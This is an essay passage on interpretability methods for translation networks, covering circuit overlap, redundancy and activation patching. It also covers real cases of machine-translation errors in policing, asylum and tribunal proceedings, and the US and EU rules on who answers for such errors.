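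This result is weaker than it sounds. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections, yet the remaining network picks the right name only 46 per cent of the time. Each circuit can do the task by itself, but in the full network the larger one doesn't make up for the loss of the smaller one. The overlap also counts connections rather than components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so two circuits with more than a thousand connections each could use many of the same heads while connecting them differently.

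The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections, which runs from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one late head to the output. By itself, it picked the right name in 87 per cent of cases. In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have dismissed all three. Because the connections form a chain, removing any one should interrupt it, so other routes must be involved.

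Whether the three connections were indispensable as a group depended on which sentences the researchers treated as one task. A search that excluded all three found no good circuit for the whole task, but Chen and colleagues did find good circuits without them when they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched for each order separately.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

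Researchers often assign an attention head a role in a task when removing the head harms performance, a probe can read the task from its output, and restoring the output repairs the harm. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether heads that meet these conditions also carry information that works in a different prompt. It uses three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

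In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time problems by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the most important head's output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt that called for adding times into one that called for subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts called for the same operation. The copied output had carried general information about its prompt, with no sign of anything specific to addition.

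None of the tested heads passed all four tests. But the full comparison covered about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and Quirke warns that it doesn't prove such heads are absent. A related procedure transferred a known task vector into a prompt that left the task open, raising the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent. It failed when the prompt explicitly specified a different task.

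Patching between the police stop and the lost car would need the same kind of control. If copying in a head's output from the police stop makes "registrar" more likely, the researcher should also copy in that head's output from a different text about a lost car. If this raises the probability of "registrar" as much, the head has not transferred the sense "inspect".

### The choice of metric and corruption

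*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines two choices required in every patching study: how to alter the input and how to measure the effect. Researchers commonly alter the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words, or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as one landmark's name with another's.

When a larger GPT-2 recalled facts, adding noise to the input produced a clear peak in the effect of the feed-forward layers around layer 16. When words were replaced instead, the peak was hardly noticeable. A researcher could therefore locate a fact in those layers or find no distinct location, depending only on how they altered the input.

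Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would detect 13 heads that an earlier, hand-built account had identified in the task of choosing between two names. When they measured effects by probability, adding noise and replacing words each detected six heads, but not the same six. With noise, one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study by creating inputs unlike those the model normally processes, and they recommend replacing words instead.

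They also recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. In an invented example, suppose the system has only two verbs to choose from, and "registrar" has a probability of 0.02 after the input has been altered. A patch that raises its logit difference by 3 lifts the probability to 0.29. A patch that lowers the difference by 3 shifts the balance between the verbs just as much, but it reduces the probability only by 0.019, to 0.001, so a researcher measuring probability could easily miss its effect.

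### What the recurring heads establish

Despite these results, there is still evidence that a small share of the heads matters for translation. Several research teams have found heads that recur across language pairs, and removing them harms translation far more than removing random heads. Such heads would be hard to find if networks compensated perfectly for removed heads, or if any set of heads worked as well as any other.

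Mąka and colleagues also found that eight heads in NLLB-200 behaved similarly in German and French, although some of them had no effect on accuracy in either language. In the smaller EuroLLM, two heads improved the translation of omitted verbs in all four target languages. Chen and colleagues also maintain that the circuits researchers discover are causally relevant, and object only to treating any one of them as the sole mechanism.

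The recurring heads therefore support the claim that some components matter much more than others, even if they don't favour "buscar" over "registrar".

### What better experiments could settle

Some of these difficulties come from the methods and have known remedies. A researcher can replace words instead of adding noise, and measure the logit difference instead of a probability. To measure compensation, she can remove head A twice, once with all later components held at their original outputs and once with those components free to change. In the car example, the effects would be 1.20 and 0.20. Both are correct, and the difference of 1.00 is the amount by which the later components compensate for the removal.

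Because heads can be redundant, they need to be removed in pairs, which is slow on a large test set. The smaller EuroLLM has 73,536 pairs of heads. One evaluation of German pronouns took 12 minutes, so testing every pair would take one processor about 14,700 hours. The same test on a single disputed sentence would take far less time, but it would still miss groups of three or more heads that can replace one another.

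Other difficulties would remain even if the experiments were perfect. Suppose an engineer tried all sixteen combinations of the four components in the car example, with no noise and no compensation. She would know exactly how their presence affects the verb, but would still find that A and B are each necessary when the other components are present and each enough when the others are absent.

She could divide the credit using, for example, the Shapley value, which adds the components one at a time in all 24 possible orders and averages how much each changes the outcome. If "buscar" counts as one and anything else as zero, A and B each receive two thirds, C receives minus one third and D receives nothing. This method ranks A and B equally, but A contributes more than B to the logit difference, 1.20 to 0.90. No further experiment could show which ranking is right, because the first is based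 on which verb the model writes and the second on the margin by which that verb wins.

The contributions also depend on which word "buscar" is compared with. All four were measured against "registrar". If the comparison word were "revisar" (to check) instead, head A might contribute nothing and head D might be decisive.

The engineer can also get "registrar" in several ways, by removing A, removing B, or strengthening layer C from −1.50 to −1.96. Each change would correct this sentence but might damage other sentences differently, which she can test. But correcting the sentence by changing one component doesn't make that component the only place where the error occurred.

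## Who answers for a wrong word, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, courts and police forces have dealt with several harmful or doubtful machine translations. In the cases described here, nobody asked which component of a network had produced the words. Only the companies that ran the services could have checked, and whether anyone needed to check depends on what they were trying to find out.

### "Buscar" at a traffic stop

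At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on a Kansas motorway. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on a laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting asked, "Can I search the car?" and took the answer as a yes. He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

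US police may search without a warrant if the person consents, but the government has to prove that the consent was voluntary and informed. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that the government had not proved this and excluded the drugs as evidence.

Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". The patrol car's camera recorded the conversation, but there was no record of what he typed or what Cruz-Zamora read. The verb at the centre of the case is therefore inferred from a separate test, which the court relied on. In that test, Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car?".

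The transcript is consistent with a misunderstanding. After one typed question, Cruz-Zamora answered that something was in front of the car and that he was going to look for it, then said he didn't understand. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." A driver who had read "buscar" as "look for" might well have given the first reply, but without the typed questions the court could not tell what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to.

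The government also argued that the mistake was Google's. Courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's error. The defence replied that the error was Wolting's. The judge found it unreasonable to rely on Google Translate for consent to a search, especially when an officer has more reliable options, so he did not need to divide the error between Google and Wolting.

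A federal court in Texas had decided a similar case the other way in 2017. An officer looked up the phrase on Google Translate and asked "Puedo buscar" while pointing at his eyes and at the vehicle. He had asked in English first, and the driver responded by opening the trunk. The officers in both cases relied on the same Spanish verb, but the Kansas judge distinguished the cases by what the people involved had done and by the testimony he had heard about Google Translate.

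Two professional interpreters had told him that Google Translate works word for word and can't take context into account. That oversimplifies how a neural system works, but in practice they had a point. Wolting's question mentioned neither a police officer nor a traffic stop, so the service never received the context that would have settled the verb.

### A greeting in the West Bank

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption wishing people a good morning. According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), Facebook automatically translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and the Israeli police arrested the man without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post.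 They released him after a few hours. A police spokeswoman told Magid that they had arrested him on suspicion of incitement (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, 2017).

The police acknowledged a mistake in translation. Facebook apologised to the man and his family through an engineering manager, whose statement appears in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. He said the company had "taken steps to address this particular issue", but did not say what they were or what had gone wrong.

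Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log proposed several explanations in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). The caption was a single colloquial word, roughly "may He give them a good morning". The system might have replaced one letter and arrived at a verb for slaughtering, or dropped one letter and arrived at a verb for hurting. It might have picked a rare dictionary sense of the correct verb, "to attack in the morning". Or it might have translated the Arabic into English and then the English into Hebrew, carrying an error from the first step into the second. The readers had no access to the model, so they could not determine which explanation was right.

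### Pronouns and place names in asylum files

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (April 2023) describes a woman who fled Afghanistan and applied for asylum in the United States. In interviews she said she had gone through one event alone. Her written statement seemed to mention companions, and a court rejected her claim because the two accounts didn't match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the papers in 2020 and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

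A later report by Context, the news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, covered more such cases. The OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, dates the story to 18 September 2023. One man, a Brazilian who cannot read, spent six months in detention. He filled in his asylum papers in a Californian detention centre with a voice recorder and a translation app. The names of his city and state came out wrong, and some sentences were reversed. His translator believes his first attempts to get released were rejected because of these errors, though she could not prove it.

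Nobody knows how common this is. Context reported an estimate by a translator with Respond Crisis Translation that 40 per cent of his Afghan cases had machine translation problems. Earlier, in April, Muhammed Yaseen, a member of the network's Afghan team, had told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40 per cent of asylum decisions to be wrong if people relied on machines. Since the figure describes actual cases in one report and a hypothetical in the other, it is better read as an experienced translator's warning than as a measurement.

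The applicants bore the consequences in both cases. Asked about such errors, Google cited its quality controls and noted that its service is free. OpenAI cited policies that barred the use of its models for high-risk government decisions on migration and asylum. Browning (2026) holds immigration lawyers partly responsible. He says they expose clients to faulty translations by relying on AI tools without vetting the results.

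### A letter translated with ChatGPT

A British immigration tribunal decided *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department* on 5 October 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter to support an Egyptian man's claim for protection, and nobody alleged that any word in it was wrong. YR first told Judge Williams that his daughter had translated the letter. The judge then noticed that it ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format". YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. *AA v SOSHD*, by the barrister Lee (2026), quotes the relevant paragraphs of the decision.

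The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this instead of the solicitors who had filed the letter. But no one argued that the translation made the evidence less credible, since a person had helped check it. The judge criticised the lawyers' handling of the document and did not ask how ChatGPT had produced the translation or the stray sentence.

### Reproducing the output

After a case like these, people may want to reproduce the translation, have it explained to the person it harmed, establish who was at fault, or prevent it from happening again. Knowing which component was responsible would help far more with some of these goals than with others.

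To reproduce a translation, an investigator needs the exact source text, the model version, any instructions the model received, the decoding settings and any candidate translations the system chose among. Even then, a service that draws its tokens at random could easily give the investigator the verb that the driver never saw. Keeping a copy of what appeared on the screen is safer. Wolting's laptop could have stored both sentences in a few hundred bytes, which would have settled the question that occupied much of the hearing.

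Such a record exposed a human interpreter's error in *DH v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). A Somali man said he had been a driver for the Ministry of Internal Security, but the transcript of his asylum interview had him working for the "Ministry of Information" in one answer and the "Ministry of International Security" in another. A judge found his account inconsistent and dismissed his appeal. A certified translation of the audio recording then showed that he had named the right ministry and that the interpreter had said "International". The Home Office's representative conceded the point, and the Upper Tribunal set the judge's decision aside without anyone having to establish why the interpreter chose that word.

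Researchers who want to find a component need the same record, because they can't patch or ablate anything until they know which model ran on which sentence.

### Explaining the output to the person affected

Cruz-Zamora needed to know that a machine had translated the question, that the officer had meant to ask about looking inside the car, and that he could refuse. It would not have helped him to learn that an attention head in layer 9 had failed to pass on enough information about "car". A competent interpreter can explain the difference between "buscar" and "registrar" in a minute.

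Input attribution explains a little more. Most people could understand a contrastive score showing that "car" favoured "registrar" over "buscar", but too weakly to change the model's choice. The score would not explain why "buscar" was the model's default.

The best explanation for the Afghan applicant was a comparison of her own words with the translation, which Mirkhail made by reading the documents. It showed the applicant and her lawyers where "we" came from and gave them evidence to put before a judge.

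### Assigning fault

Courts assign fault by asking what a person or an organisation should have done. In the Kansas case, proof that a particular component had caused "buscar" would have supported the government's claim that the mistake was Google's. It would not have justified the search, because the judge objected to an officer relying on the service for that purpose.

It can matter which stage of a system failed, particularly when different companies supply the stages. For example, the selection procedure was at fault for the Russian texts that Kanojia and colleagues found among translations meant for Kazakh. If one firm had supplied the translating models and another the selection procedure, the log of candidates and scores would have been good evidence against the second firm, and nobody would have needed to examine a network's layers.

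A claim against a developer would probably depend on what the developer knew. Complaints, test results and warnings to users are the natural evidence for that. A study of attention heads might show that engineers had found a defect and left it in place, but their emails about the study would be more damaging than the study itself.

### Preventing a repeat

Knowledge of a model's components is most useful for repair. Mąka and colleagues trained one attention head in a model, which raised its accuracy on German pronouns by almost five points. An engineer who knew of a similar head for verbs and their objects could start there.

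She would still have to test the repair on whole sentences. Suppose she has 100 sentences in which "search" means "inspect" and 100 in which it means "look for" (the numbers are invented). She tries two remedies, one inside the model and one outside it.

| | Wrong verbs, "inspect" sentences | Wrong verbs, "look for" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40 | 3 |
| One head strengthened | 8 | 29 |
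| A sentence about the situation added to the input | 10 | 3 |

Strengthening the head corrects the officer's question but introduces errors in many others, so the total falls only from 43 errors to 37, whereas the added sentence reduces it to 13. The engineer could have obtained these counts without knowing which head she had changed.

Some repairs don't involve a model. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, an interpreter's blog post (rpstranslations, 2026), recounts a 2018 traffic stop in Pennsylvania in which a trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone with Google Translate back and forth. One of the driver's answers came out as a sentence about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. In 2021 an appeal court upheld the exclusion of the evidence. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but hadn't used them. A police force that requires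 the form prevents the error with "buscar" and any error that a future version of the app may introduce.

### What the law requires

American health law has the most direct rule on machine translation among those considered here. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its regulations cover patients with limited English. The regulations (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024) require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. When the regulations require interpretation of spoken conversation, providers must offer a qualified interpreter.

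The Department of Health and Human Services explained these duties to providers in a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. According to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a critical document must be reviewed "as soon as practicable". That wording seems to allow a hospital to use a translation in an emergency and have it reviewed afterwards, when the patient may already have acted on it.

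The review rule was still part of the federal code in July 2026, but its enforcement is less certain. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), published in October by a health policy research organisation, describes a new rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, under which HHS will no longer treat a policy as discriminatory only because its effects are unequal. Section 1557 takes its ban on discrimination by race and national origin from Title VI, so the change may weaken some complaints about language access. But the duty to have critical translations reviewed doesn't depend on proving an unequal effect, and a change to Title VI doesn't by itself remove it.

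The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no comparable rule for translation. It sorts AI systems by use, and Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in policing, the courts and the examination of asylum applications. Article 86 covers decisions that are based on such a system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

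A request for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes to the deployer, the organisation that used the system, which usually can't see inside the model. The article doesn't require the deployer to identify the layer or attention head involved. An asylum office could plausibly comply by disclosing that software had translated the applicant's statement, which translated passages the office had relied on, and the original wording.

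A translation system may also fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. Recital 53, an introductory passage used to interpret the articles, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example, on the grounds that the output can have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The Afghan woman's statement is a counterexample, since one mistranslated pronoun decided the assessment.

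If a similar case arose in the EU, her lawyers could argue that an applicant's own testimony is evidence and not an "initial document", a phrase that the Act doesn't define, and that a recital can't override the condition that the system must pose no significant risk. If they lost, their client would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The system would also be exempt from the Act's requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs, which an applicant would need to find the error.

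*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (July 2026), reports that amendments have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

### Is internal evidence needed?

The case against it starts with when a translation does harm, which is when somebody acts on it. Wolting knew that he was asking a man to give up a constitutional right, while Google's service received a five-word question. He was much better placed to see that the wording mattered, and he could have called an interpreter. A duty to check also covers every kind of translator, including a closed app, next year's model, and the interpreter who said "International".

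British courts already take this approach to legal documents with invented citations. The Upper Tribunal, in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), held that lawyers must make sure their arguments are factually and legally accurate. When the Crown Prosecution Service cited two cases that did not exist, it accepted that AI had probably invented them. But it told the judge that the "operative cause" was a lawyer's failure to verify them, according to Rowe in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*.

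On this view, evidence about components could even weaken accountability. An officer might blame a faulty attention head to excuse his own carelessness. And because different circuits can each produce the same behaviour, an opposing expert could name other components with equally good evidence, and the judge would have to choose between two technically sound explanations.

But a duty to check translations is useful only if the people who have it are able to check them. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Context that errors are very likely to go uncaught because the user speaks only one language. Wolting judged the translations by whether the driver's answers seemed appropriate. In *AA*, the solicitors overlooked a stray sentence in English, so they probably would not have spotted a wrong verb in a letter in Arabic.

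Official checks can be just as limited. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, investigates two AI tools at the British Home Office, one of which summarises asylum cases. Experts had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. These tools summarise and search rather than translate, but the Home Office may not check translations any more carefully.

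A reviewer who changes "we" back to "I" corrects only one file. If the tool makes the same error in every statement of a certain form, other applicants will fail for the same reason, but each judge will see only an isolated contradiction. Defenders of internal evidence can fairly say that individual checks are badly suited to finding a common cause.

The usual reply is that common faults show up in the output. A tester can translate a thousand statements and count the pronouns. Researchers used this method to establish that translation models favour masculine forms. A tool that only compared the meaning of the source and the translation detected hallucinations better than a measure taken from inside the model.

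Counting works well once someone knows what to count. The bulldozer caption is a harder case because each explanation of the error implies different further errors. If the system confused similar spellings, other harmless words one letter away from a violent one are at risk. If it chose a rare dictionary sense, ordinary words with obscure meanings are at risk. If the error came through English, it might affect many language pairs. The repairs would also differ. More colloquial Arabic in the training data might help with an unfamiliar greeting, while a faulty step through English might call for direct training on Arabic and Hebrew. Engineers could use evidence from inside the system to decide where to look before another error leads to an arrest.

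All of these predictions concern translations, so anyone with access to the version of the model that made the error could have tested them by changing a letter, trying other greetings or comparing the English with the Hebrew. Such tests would probably have been the quickest way to narrow down the cause in 2017. But Facebook altered its service within days, and a test on the altered service could show only that the reported phrase was now translated correctly, not whether the engineers had repaired a general fault or merely blocked one phrase.

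Tests on sentences also can't show whether a model uses "car" in the encoder or in the decoder. An engineer who wants to change how the model uses the word has to intervene on its components to find out.

This gives providers a reason to keep old model versions and let independent investigators run them, but it doesn't justify a court waiting for the result before deciding who was at fault. A company whose own tests show that its service keeps turning "I" into "we" knows enough to warn its users, even if its engineers need months to find out why.
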